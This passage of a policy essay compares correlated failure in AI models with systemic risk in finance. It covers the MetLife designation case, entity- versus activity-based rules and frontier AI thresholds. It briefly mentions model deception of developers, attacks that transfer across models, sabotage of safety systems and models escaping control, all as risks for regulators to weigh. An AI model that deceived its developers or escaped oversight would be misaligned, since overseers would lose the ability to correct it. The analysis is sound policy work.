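Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. The method works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested it with twelve language models on 224 programming problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. A vote among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given, and the figure was below 30 per cent when all the versions came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or instructions. Part of the shortfall may again come from some test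 inputs being harder than others.

People can also fail together. In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers who worked separately wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Replacing AI systems with people would therefore not make failures independent. Still, Kim and colleagues cite research on creative tasks in which language models' responses were much more similar to each other than people's were.

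Tieman and Markou tested whether choosing models carefully could do better than choosing them at random. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, made by 20 providers, and measured how well pairs of responses compressed together. If compressing two texts together saves much more space than compressing them separately, the texts have a lot of structure in common. Models whose responses differed more by this measure also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The researchers then picked groups of five models with the most varied responses. Majority votes by these groups were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other groups of equally capable models.

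That removes about one wrong answer in ten, a useful but small improvement. Tieman and Markou think it is small partly because there is little variety to choose from. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, suggests that this is because vendors train their models on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and test them on the same benchmarks. It also warns that ways of fooling one model can work on others, so a panel of models from different vendors may be vulnerable to the same attacks as well as prone to the same ordinary mistakes.

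Together, the measurements support a weaker assumption than the one in Theorem 2.4. Models from different companies are neither independent nor identical. A second model gives some protection, but a buyer who judges protection by the number of vendors will overestimate it.

### Outages at shared providers

Wrong answers on tests are also very different from a rare event in which every agent loses 100, and outages are a closer match. In June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and for hours ChatGPT and other companies' products that ran on OpenAI's models returned errors. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unreachable for many people. Someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once because both companies relied on Cloudflare.

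The most damaging example comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries lost systems on the same day.

These cases leave little doubt that people who share a provider experience common shocks. They are weaker evidence of how bad an AI shock could be. During an outage, everyone can see that the service is down, and most of the harm stops when it comes back. A model that kept running but gave subtly wrong advice could do damage for much longer before anyone noticed, and we have no comparable record for estimating how often that will happen.

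### Repairing a shared model for everyone

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a vendor that runs the model on its own servers can repair it for all its customers at once. In 2007, nobody could replace the bad mortgages on every bank's books overnight. In the example above, if quick repairs cut the loss per agent in a shock from 100 to 10, expected shortfall falls from 21 to 3, whereas dividing the agents among five models left it at 21.

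A shared system can also outperform separate ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) reports simulations of hiring in which firms did best when they all used one system that combined several algorithms, slightly worse when each used its own algorithm, and worst when they all relied on a single algorithm. The benefit came from combining sources of information, so a vendor that sells everyone the same single model does not automatically provide it.

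The best argument for sharing a model is that its vendor can repair it quickly, but only after someone has noticed the fault. By then, the fault may have caused harm that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database with no backup. The repair also applies only to the vendor's own service. If competing models have the same weakness, their developers have to find their own fixes, and people who have downloaded a model to run on their own computers may never install one.

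Updates can cause common shocks as well as fix them. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in little more than an hour, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand. A customer who tested a model last month may be using a different one today, so Nagaraj and Lee would retest after every version change. They also recommend releasing updates in stages. If a vendor tries an update on 5 per cent of its users first and catches the fault there, the average loss per agent falls from 100 to 5, and expected shortfall is only 2.

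The two remedies conflict when the update is an urgent repair. Releasing it to 5 per cent of users first leaves the other 95 per cent with a known fault, while releasing it to everyone at once risks giving them all a new fault.

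## The MetLife case and the choice between designating firms and activities

A regulator that wants to prevent joint failures has to decide whom its rules should cover. Entity-based regulation applies to a firm as a whole because of characteristics such as its size. Activity-based regulation applies to anyone who carries out a particular activity, such as lending securities. Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI, where rules can apply to developers, models or uses. US financial regulators have changed their minds twice since 2012 about which approach to try first, and in March 2026 they proposed to change again. Much of their argument goes back to a court case that the insurer MetLife won in 2016.

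### How FSOC designates a company

In 2008 the US government had to rescue AIG, an insurer that was not subject to banks' capital requirements. Two years later, in section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) the power to put a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, a decision called designation. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of FSOC's voting members, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs the council.

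A company is eligible for designation if financial activities account for at least 85 per cent of its revenue or assets. FSOC can designate it if "material financial distress" at the company, or its size, connections or mix of activities, could threaten US financial stability. Congress requires FSOC to consider ten factors, including leverage, short-term funding, links to other large firms and existing regulation.

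In 2012 guidance, FSOC sorted these factors into six categories. It would judge how much damage a company's distress could do from its size, its connections and how easily other firms could replace its services, and how vulnerable the company was to distress from its leverage, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already supervised it. The distinction between potential damage and vulnerability later decided the MetLife case.

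FSOC began by screening companies against fixed thresholds. A company advanced if it had at least $50 billion of assets and one other warning sign, such as $20 billion of debt or assets worth 15 times its capital. FSOC then studied the remaining companies, without telling them, using public information and other regulators' files. Only those that reached a third stage learned they were under review, and they could then submit evidence and ask for a hearing.

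A designated company has to meet Federal Reserve rules on capital, leverage, liquidity and concentrated exposures. It also has to plan for its own orderly failure.

### The four designated companies

FSOC has designated four companies under section 113. None of them is still designated (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

| Company | Designated | Left the list | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, insurer | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote, after AIG had cut its debt and derivatives |
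| GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote, after GE Capital had shed more than half its assets |
| Prudential Financial, insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote, although Prudential had grown |
| MetLife, insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital is the strongest example in favor of designation, because it gave up much of the business that had made it dangerous. But banks and other investors bought its loans, so the effect on the whole financial system depends on how safely those buyers funded them.

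### The case against MetLife

FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under review. Over the next year and a half, FSOC staff met the company's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014 FSOC voted 9–1 to designate the company. The member whose seat Congress had reserved for an insurance expert cast the vote against.

FSOC argued that distress at MetLife could spread in two ways. Firms that had lent to MetLife or traded with it could lose money, including the holders of $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife's promises to repay. MetLife might also have to sell assets quickly, which would push down prices and hurt other firms with similar holdings. FSOC added that existing regulators could not prevent either outcome, and that MetLife's complexity would make winding it up slow and uncertain.

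MetLife sued, and in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), federal district judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation. She rejected MetLife's claim that it was ineligible because its foreign business, more than 30 per cent of its assets, did not count as financial. But she faulted how FSOC had dealt with the likelihood of distress, the size of the losses and the cost to MetLife.

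### Was distress likely?

FSOC had assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered what would happen next, without asking how likely that distress was. MetLife objected that FSOC had promised in its 2012 guidance to assess a company's vulnerability to distress. FSOC replied that all six of its categories had always concerned only the effects of distress. Collyer found this plainly inconsistent with the guidance. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives reasons, but FSOC insisted that it had changed nothing.

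On that point the ruling is hard to fault. It is less convincing where the judge treats the guidance as a promise to estimate the probability of distress. She relied on a sentence in which FSOC described highly leveraged and lightly supervised firms as "more likely to be more vulnerable", but FSOC could compare companies' leverage and funding without estimating any company's chance of failing.

The ruling also did not establish that the law requires an estimate of how likely distress is. Congress asked whether distress "could" pose a threat, which assumes the distress occurs. FSOC might well have won this point if it had said from the start that it would not consider likelihood.

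FSOC has a reason to consider how likely a company is to fail, since one that will almost certainly never fail is a poor target for expensive regulation, however much damage its failure would do. But regulators are bad at recognising such companies. AIG still had a credit rating in the AA range the day before its rescue, so a likelihood test in 2007 might have cleared the company that prompted Congress to act.

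### How large would the losses be?

FSOC added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife and treated the total as evidence of a threat. Collyer objected that FSOC had never estimated how much those firms would lose, which of them would get into trouble or how markets would then break down. The phrase "could sustain losses" recurs throughout FSOC's decision without figures. But in its 2012 guidance, FSOC had defined a threat as an impairment severe enough to do "significant damage" to the economy.

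MetLife wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from the exposures. FSOC refused because lenders who seized the collateral might sell it, which would lower prices and spread the losses to others.

FSOC was right that collateral can shift risk instead of removing it, as the fire sales of 2008 had shown. But it counted the full amount MetLife owed as exposure, without subtracting collateral, and then counted the danger from forced sales as well, without estimating how far prices would fall. If MetLife owed a lender $100 and the lender held $95 of collateral, FSOC would count $100 of exposure, although the lender could lose at most $5 if the collateral kept its value, or $14.50 if forced sales reduced its price by 10 per cent.

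This was the soundest of the three grounds. Gross exposure is a poor guide to loss, because lenders may hold collateral and can often recover part of an unsecured debt when a borrower fails. Still, the judge's standard favours the kinds of damage that are easiest to calculate. After Lehman failed, creditors withdrew funding from firms that merely resembled it, and nobody could have predicted which ones from a table of exposures to Lehman.

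FSOC also made its task harder by relying only on the effects of MetLife's distress. The judge observed that FSOC's reasoning would have suited the other standard in section 113, under which a company's size and connections can themselves pose a threat.

### What would designation cost?

FSOC deliberately did not consider what designation would cost MetLife, because Congress had not told it to carry out a cost-benefit analysis. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case about pollution from power plants. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not ignore costs when it decided whether regulation was "appropriate and necessary". The agency had estimated those costs at $9.6 billion a year.

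Section 113 also contains the word "appropriate". After the ten factors, it tells FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. The judge reasoned that cost could be such a factor, because billions of dollars of regulatory expense might make MetLife itself more vulnerable.

This is the weakest part of the ruling. In the pollution case, "appropriate" was part of the test for regulating at all, but in section 113 it appears in a catch-all clause that lets FSOC choose which extra risks to consider. Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act explicitly require cost-benefit analysis. The idea that cost creates risk is also doubtful when the cost comes from a capital requirement, because extra capital makes the company less likely to fail, even if it reduces shareholders' returns.

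MetLife did have a fair complaint about timing. FSOC designated it before the Federal Reserve had written its rules for designated insurers, so nobody knew how large an obligation the designation would impose. The lack of rules would also have made a serious cost estimate difficult.

Comparing costs with benefits is sensible policy, but the result can depend on a number nobody can measure. Suppose a crisis costs 20 per cent of a year's GDP, in line with the IMF average for recessions that followed banking trouble. In an economy of $17.5 trillion, about the size of America's in 2014, that is $3.5 trillion. If designating one insurer makes such a crisis 0.1 percentage points less likely each year, the expected annual benefit is $3.5 billion. If the reduction is 0.001 percentage points, the benefit is $35 million. Crises are too rare for anyone to tell which figure is closer to the truth, whereas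 the company can estimate its own costs in detail.

One possible cost to the company, the loss of cheap borrowing based on an expected government rescue, is also a gain for taxpayers.

### The abandoned appeal

The government appealed within two weeks of the ruling. It dropped the appeal in January 2018, a year after the first Trump administration took office, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Simpson Thacher (2016), another law firm, described the decision as largely procedural, but said the case also showed how hard it is for regulators to define systemic risk in measurable terms. Under the ruling, FSOC could have designated MetLife again with a better explanation, but it did not try.

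Jonathan Gould, a former lawyer for MetLife, now has a vote on FSOC as Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of national banks. In remarks released by his agency, the OCC (2026), he called the government's pursuit of MetLife "among the most egregious abuses of government power" of his 25-year career. That description is hard to reconcile with the ruling, which went against FSOC because it had explained its decision poorly and ignored costs.

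### The rules of 2019, 2023 and 2026

FSOC wrote most of MetLife's arguments into new guidance in 2019. It would look first for risky activities and ask existing regulators to deal with them, and would consider designating a company only if that failed. It also promised to assess how likely the company was to fall into distress, and to designate it only if the benefits justified the costs. In 2023, under the Biden administration, FSOC removed all three commitments. It argued that it could respond better to threats if it did not have to try one tool before another.

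On 25 March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to propose *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), which would restore most of the 2019 approach.

| Guidance | Activities first? | Likelihood of distress? | Cost-benefit analysis? | Meaning of a "threat" to financial stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No | Disputed in the MetLife case | No | Impairment that would do "significant damage" to the economy |
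| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Impairment that would do "severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | No | No | No | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy |
| 2026 (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Impairment that would do "severe damage" to the economy |

Under the proposal, FSOC would assess the likelihood of a firm's distress but would not require a finding that distress is reasonably likely, because it accepts that failures are hard to predict. It would use the assessment to identify what could cause distress and how much designation might help.

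The proposal also has new elements. FSOC would consider obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as possible risks to financial stability. After a preliminary review, it would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove a threat, and it would generally expect them to take those steps within 180 days. A company could then avoid designation by becoming safer, whereas GE Capital was designated first and had its designation removed after it shrank.

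The plan's weakness is that FSOC cannot write rules for activities. It can ask another agency to act, and under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act it can publish recommendations, but these are not binding. Sullivan & Cromwell note that FSOC can suggest legislation to Congress if no agency has authority over the activity. Designation is therefore its strongest tool, but under the proposal it would usually come last. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), from three campaign groups, objects that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) agrees that companies would face less risk of designation, but expects that regulators may examine whole markets more closely.

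Designation is also slow. MetLife's took 17 months from the first notice to the vote, and the proposal would add steps. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, and Lehman followed only six months later. FSOC can shorten its procedures in an emergency, but by then a troubled company would struggle to raise capital. Designation therefore has to happen in calm years to be much use, but Crockett observed that measured risk is lowest in those years.

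The comment period on the proposal closed on 14 May. Staff presented the comments at FSOC's July meeting, and FSOC would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The official account of the next meeting, reproduced in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), covers bank supervision, fraud and FSOC's budget but does not mention the guidance. FSOC appears not to have issued a final version by early December, which would leave the 2023 guidance in force.

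The wording may matter less than the fight over it suggests, because FSOC has designated no company under section 113 since MetLife, even after it made designation easier in 2023.

### What activity rules catch and what they miss

The main argument for activity-based rules is that they treat the same activity the same way, whichever firm carries it out. Suppose two insurers sell the same savings product and FSOC designates only the larger one. The larger insurer has to cover the cost of stricter rules, so it raises its price, and customers move to its rival, along with the risk. A rule for the product itself would cover both insurers, so it would not push business from one to the other.

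Activity rules can also deal with shared exposures among small firms. If a hundred funds own the same securities and all have to sell them in the same week, they could cause a fire sale even though none of them is important enough to designate. A limit on how much each fund can borrow against those securities would reduce the danger.

But some risks come from the way a firm combines activities that are reasonably safe on their own. A company can safely take money that customers can withdraw at any time if it keeps the money in cash, and it can make ten-year loans without risking a run if it has borrowed the money for ten years. If it instead funds ten-year loans with money that customers can withdraw tomorrow, it can suffer a run.

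In their 2022 BIS paper, *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Claudio Borio, Stijn Claessens and Nikola Tarashev define activity-based rules as constraints on an activity by itself, and entity-based rules as constraints on a combination of activities within a firm. A regulator needs activity-based rules if it can make an important activity resilient directly, and entity-based rules if it can do so only by making the firms that perform it resilient. On this view, "same activity, same rules" is a poor guide when the activity is riskier in one firm than in another.

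Capital is a good example because all of a firm's activities draw on the same capital. Suppose a firm has capital of 10 and two activities, each of which could lose 8. Two separate rules might each require the firm to have capital of at least 8. The firm passes both, but it is insolvent if both losses happen at once. Regulators could require a separate 8 for each activity, 16 in total, but that is too much if the two losses never coincide. To set the right figure, someone has to look at the whole firm.

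AIG had this problem in 2008. Besides selling credit default swaps, it lent out securities that belonged to its life insurers and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage bonds. Both businesses depended on the mortgage market, and in September 2008 both needed cash at the same time. Rules for each activity could have made AIG much safer, but only a supervisor of the whole company would have been well placed to see that a fall in the mortgage market would hurt both.

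International insurance supervisors have nevertheless moved towards monitoring activities. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, listed nine insurers as systemically important worldwide, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors had developed the method for choosing them. In 2019 the association adopted a framework that also tracks risky activities across the whole industry. The board then suspended its list and dropped it in 2022.

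The change suits insurance better than it would suit banking. Most policyholders cannot withdraw their money as quickly as bank depositors can, and many pay a penalty for withdrawing early, so an insurer's ordinary business is less prone to runs. The greater danger tends to come from sidelines such as AIG's, which supervisors can regulate as activities. The association still collects data on individual large insurers, however. The Financial Stability Board also still publishes a list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose ordinary business is to fund long-term loans with withdrawable deposits.

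## Regulating AI developers, models or uses

Lawmakers can aim AI rules at the companies that develop models, at the models themselves or at what people do with them. Rules for companies are entity-based, like FSOC's designation of AIG, and rules for uses, such as ranking job applicants, are activity-based.

Rules for AI models have no exact counterpart in finance. Financial regulators write rules for products, such as a type of savings account, but each product has a narrow purpose and fixed terms. A single AI model can draft emails, write software and advise doctors for thousands of organisations at once, and its developer can change it after release.

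The trigger that brings someone under a law can also differ from what the law regulates. For example, a law might apply to any company that has trained a very large model and then regulate everything the company does.

### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should apply mainly to large developers. It starts with the weaknesses of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Nobody had shown that models above that threshold were especially dangerous. Supporters saw the threshold as a rough way to single out the generation of models after GPT-4.

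In the same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Such a model does better when it reasons for longer, so part of its ability comes from computing power used after training. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics.

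Training compute is also hard to measure. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate the data it learns from. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 operations only if generating the data counts as training. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and training that continues after release. States could decide differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models too.

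A law could instead apply to models that behave dangerously, for instance by deceiving their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers disagree about how to measure such behaviour, and that companies would have a reason not to look for it.

Their other main argument is that much of the risk arises inside the company, often before it releases anything. Someone could steal a secret method for building powerful models, or an employee could sabotage safety systems. A company might also own a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it, and the two could be dangerous only in combination. Testing each model separately would not reveal that danger, just as regulating AIG's two businesses separately would not have revealed that both depended on the mortgage market.

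Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose safe products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong at the bank. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous because of what their maker does after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

They therefore suggest a trigger based on spending. In their illustrative wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research term covers developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of reasoning and solving problems in many fields at least about as well as a typical person. They would also consider a trigger that combined spending with training compute.

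Legislators can follow companies' budgets more easily than training methods, and the list of the biggest spenders changes more slowly than the list of the best models. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let a regulator concentrate on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. The regulator could require regular reports on everything a company was training or using, without defining when a modified model becomes a new one.

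Spending is also hard to measure precisely. If a company uses one data centre for both research and serving customers, its accountants can divide the cost in more than one way. This matters for a company near the threshold, but one that spends $5 billion on research would struggle to make it look like $900 million.

### What a company trigger misses

Spending is an even less direct measure of danger than compute. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point out that compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. A company can spend $2 billion on a mediocre model, while a small firm that has learned from others' methods might build a dangerous one for much less.

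The small firm could then publish its model's weights, the numbers that people need to run their own copies. The rules would not apply to the firm, and nobody could recall the copies. Even if a large company published the weights, rules for that company would not apply to the people who downloaded the model and removed its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier, but they reply that the most advanced models would still pose risks of their own, so rules for the leading companies would be necessary even if they were not enough.

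The size of this gap depends partly on how many companies can build leading models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected many more to do so if progress stopped depending on enormous training runs. That increase has not happened yet in the United States. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September 2026 Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models.

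A company could also try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among affiliates. Toner and Fist, who summarised workshops on how to define frontier AI, give a similar example from finance. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers would find this harder, because courts and bank regulators already have tests for common control and there are so few frontier companies that an attempt to split one would be obvious.

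Rules for AI developers also don't cover deployers, the organisations that use AI. If half of a country's hospitals triage patients with the same model, rules for the developer could make that model more reliable. A rule on using AI for triage could require the hospitals to keep enough trained staff to take over when the model fails, which developer rules could not do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of use-based regulation is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many users to write impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, banking or health care. A small business might have needed one to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also have little chance of detecting a fault that a model acquired in training, such as a tendency to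 deceive.

These objections are strong against a law that covers every important use of AI, but much weaker against a narrow one, such as a requirement that hospitals be able to sort patients without their usual model. American legislators have mostly avoided regulating uses. A federal draft from June 2026 leaves most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

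### State laws and federal bills

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets out two tiers of AI developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks.

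The upper tier's trigger and duties both combine regulation of models with regulation of companies. The framework has to address model theft and the use of models inside the company, which are among the risks that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan. But it has to cover only models above the compute threshold, and for smaller models the law merely encourages developers to report incidents. Most of the duties might therefore not apply to a successor to o1-mini, even if its developer was in the upper tier.

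The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. It originally relied on compute and a training cost of $100 million, but the final version follows California's test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Act exempts universities' academic research. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer it, and large developers will share the cost. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

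Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds, but large developers must also pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that neither California nor New York requires these audits.

Congress has not settled on what should trigger AI regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes another House bill, H.R. 9925, as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, by 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared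 committee but none had reached the House floor. In the Senate, negotiators were drafting a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has a more detailed federal plan. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would inspect them continuously, an approach based on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

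| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Model |
| California, New York and Illinois, lower tier | More than 10^26 operations | Model |
| California, New York and Illinois, upper tier | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Hybrid |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Model |
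| ARI's plan | At least 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training costs | Hybrid |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | More than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Company |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it exceeds a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of users.

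The choice of threshold matters most for unusual companies. The four below are invented.

| Company | Upper tier of the state laws | ARI's plan | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up with no revenue that spends $2 billion on AI research, including $500 million on training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| A retailer with $50 billion of revenue that spends $300 million on training one model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | No |
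| An AI company with $5 billion of revenue and $3 billion of research spending, whose largest model took 6 × 10^25 operations | No | No | Yes |
| A software firm with $2 billion of revenue that adapts someone else's open model, at little cost, for half the country's hospitals | No | No | No |

A revenue test can miss a start-up that builds a dangerous model before it has sold anything. California's legislators acknowledged gaps in their law, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require further legislation.

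### Applying the MetLife ruling to an AI developer

Nobody could bring a case like MetLife's against the thresholds in the state laws, because the thresholds are numerical and no official has to decide that a particular developer is dangerous. Bullock and colleagues note that a company can challenge an agency's definition on legal grounds that are not available against a statute. The drawback is that only legislators can change the numbers. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

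Suppose instead that Congress let an agency designate any AI developer whose failure could seriously disrupt essential services. The agency designates a company whose model sorts emergency patients in 2,000 hospitals, and the company sues with the three arguments that worked for MetLife. Unlike FSOC in 2016, the agency could not rely on *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, because the Supreme Court has since ended it.

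A court would probably not demand an estimate of how likely the company was to fail unless the law or the agency's own guidance called for one, as the judge thought FSOC's guidance did. The agency would have trouble producing a convincing estimate anyway, because there is no good record of failures subtler than outages. It could still compare developers' precautions, such as whether they release updates in stages.

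ARI would set a stricter test for emergencies. Officials could halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. That test is reasonable for an emergency ban, but applying it to designation would make designation almost useless, because designation is meant to come before the danger is imminent.

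A court would be much more likely to demand an estimate of the losses. The number of hospitals that use the model is like the gross exposure in FSOC's case against MetLife, because it shows who could be hurt but not how badly. A backup system, like collateral, reduces the loss, but perhaps not in a crisis, when the backup may fail for the same reason as the original.

Say the model is down for 24 hours, and each hospital without it loses $100,000 an hour.

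| Assumption | Hospitals affected for the full 24 hours | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| No hospital has a backup | 2,000 | $4.8 billion |
| 1,500 hospitals switch to a backup after an hour | 500 | $1.35 billion |
| 750 of those backups run on the same cloud service and fail too | 1,250 | $3.1 billion |

An agency could make such an estimate for a real outage if it had the power to ask hospitals which models they use and what their backups run on. The reports that California and New York require from developers mainly cover the developers' own models and precautions, so they would not provide this information. Any estimate of the losses from a model helping with a biological weapon would be mostly guesswork.

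Whether a court would require a cost-benefit analysis is harder to predict. The MetLife ruling came from a single district judge and does not bind other courts, and Congress could settle the matter by stating whether the agency must weigh costs. A cautious agency would prepare an analysis anyway. Instead of estimating the probability of a failure, it could calculate how much designation would have to reduce that probability to justify its cost. If designation cost $50 million a year and an outage cost $3.1 billion, designation would pay for itself if it made such an outage about 1.6 percentage points less likely each year. If the outage cost $1.35 billion, the required reduction would be 3.7 points. The agency would still have to persuade the judge that its rules could achieve that reduction.

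### Dangerous models and dependent customers

A regulator could designate an AI developer because its models are dangerous or because many others depend on them. The state laws mostly designate developers for the first reason. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. But the incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The imagined hospital outage could cost $3.1 billion and kill patients without meeting this definition, because the model would have done none of these things.

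The $500 million revenue test is at best a rough measure of dependence. A company with that much revenue probably has many customers, but they may be buying something other than AI. Legislators included the test mainly to spare smaller companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies relied on a system, an attack on it could do dramatic harm even if the model had no dangerous abilities. But their spending trigger does not measure this dependence either. It would cover a company with a huge research budget and few customers, but not a software firm that supplies half the country's hospitals.

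One suggestion from Toner and Fist's workshops, to consider how embedded a model is in society, comes closer. It resembles the EU's special rules for online platforms with very large numbers of users. European financial regulators already designate some technology suppliers because many banks depend on them, and there is a proposal for a similar tier of systemically important AI institutions.

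## Stricter requirements for systemically important firms

Once a regulator has identified a firm as systemically important, it has to decide how much stricter the firm's rules should be. For the world's largest banks, a formula sets an extra capital requirement, called a surcharge, based on data about each bank. Mehta has proposed something similar for AI developers, who would face extra testing and restrictions instead of a capital surcharge.

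### From a bank's data to its surcharge

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, designed the scoring method for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes the American version, which has five equally weighted categories. In each category, the bank divides its own figure by a global total. Without caps, a bank that did all the world's business in every category would score 10,000 points.

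The table scores an invented bank. Most categories combine several measures, which are merged here into one share.

| Category | Examples of what it covers | Bank's share of the global total | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans, other assets and lending commitments | 3% | 60 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms | 4% | 80 |
| Substitutability | Payments and other services that are hard to replace | 6% | 100 |
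| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | 3.5% | 70 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreigners and debts to them | 2% | 40 |
| Total | | | 350 |

For size, the bank gets 3 per cent of 10,000, or 300, and the category counts for a fifth of the score, so it adds 60 points. The bank's share of payments and similar services would add 120 points, but the rules cap that category at 100. The cap is odd in a measure of how hard a bank would be to replace, because a bank that handled 20 per cent of the world's payments would score no more for them than one that handled 5 per cent.

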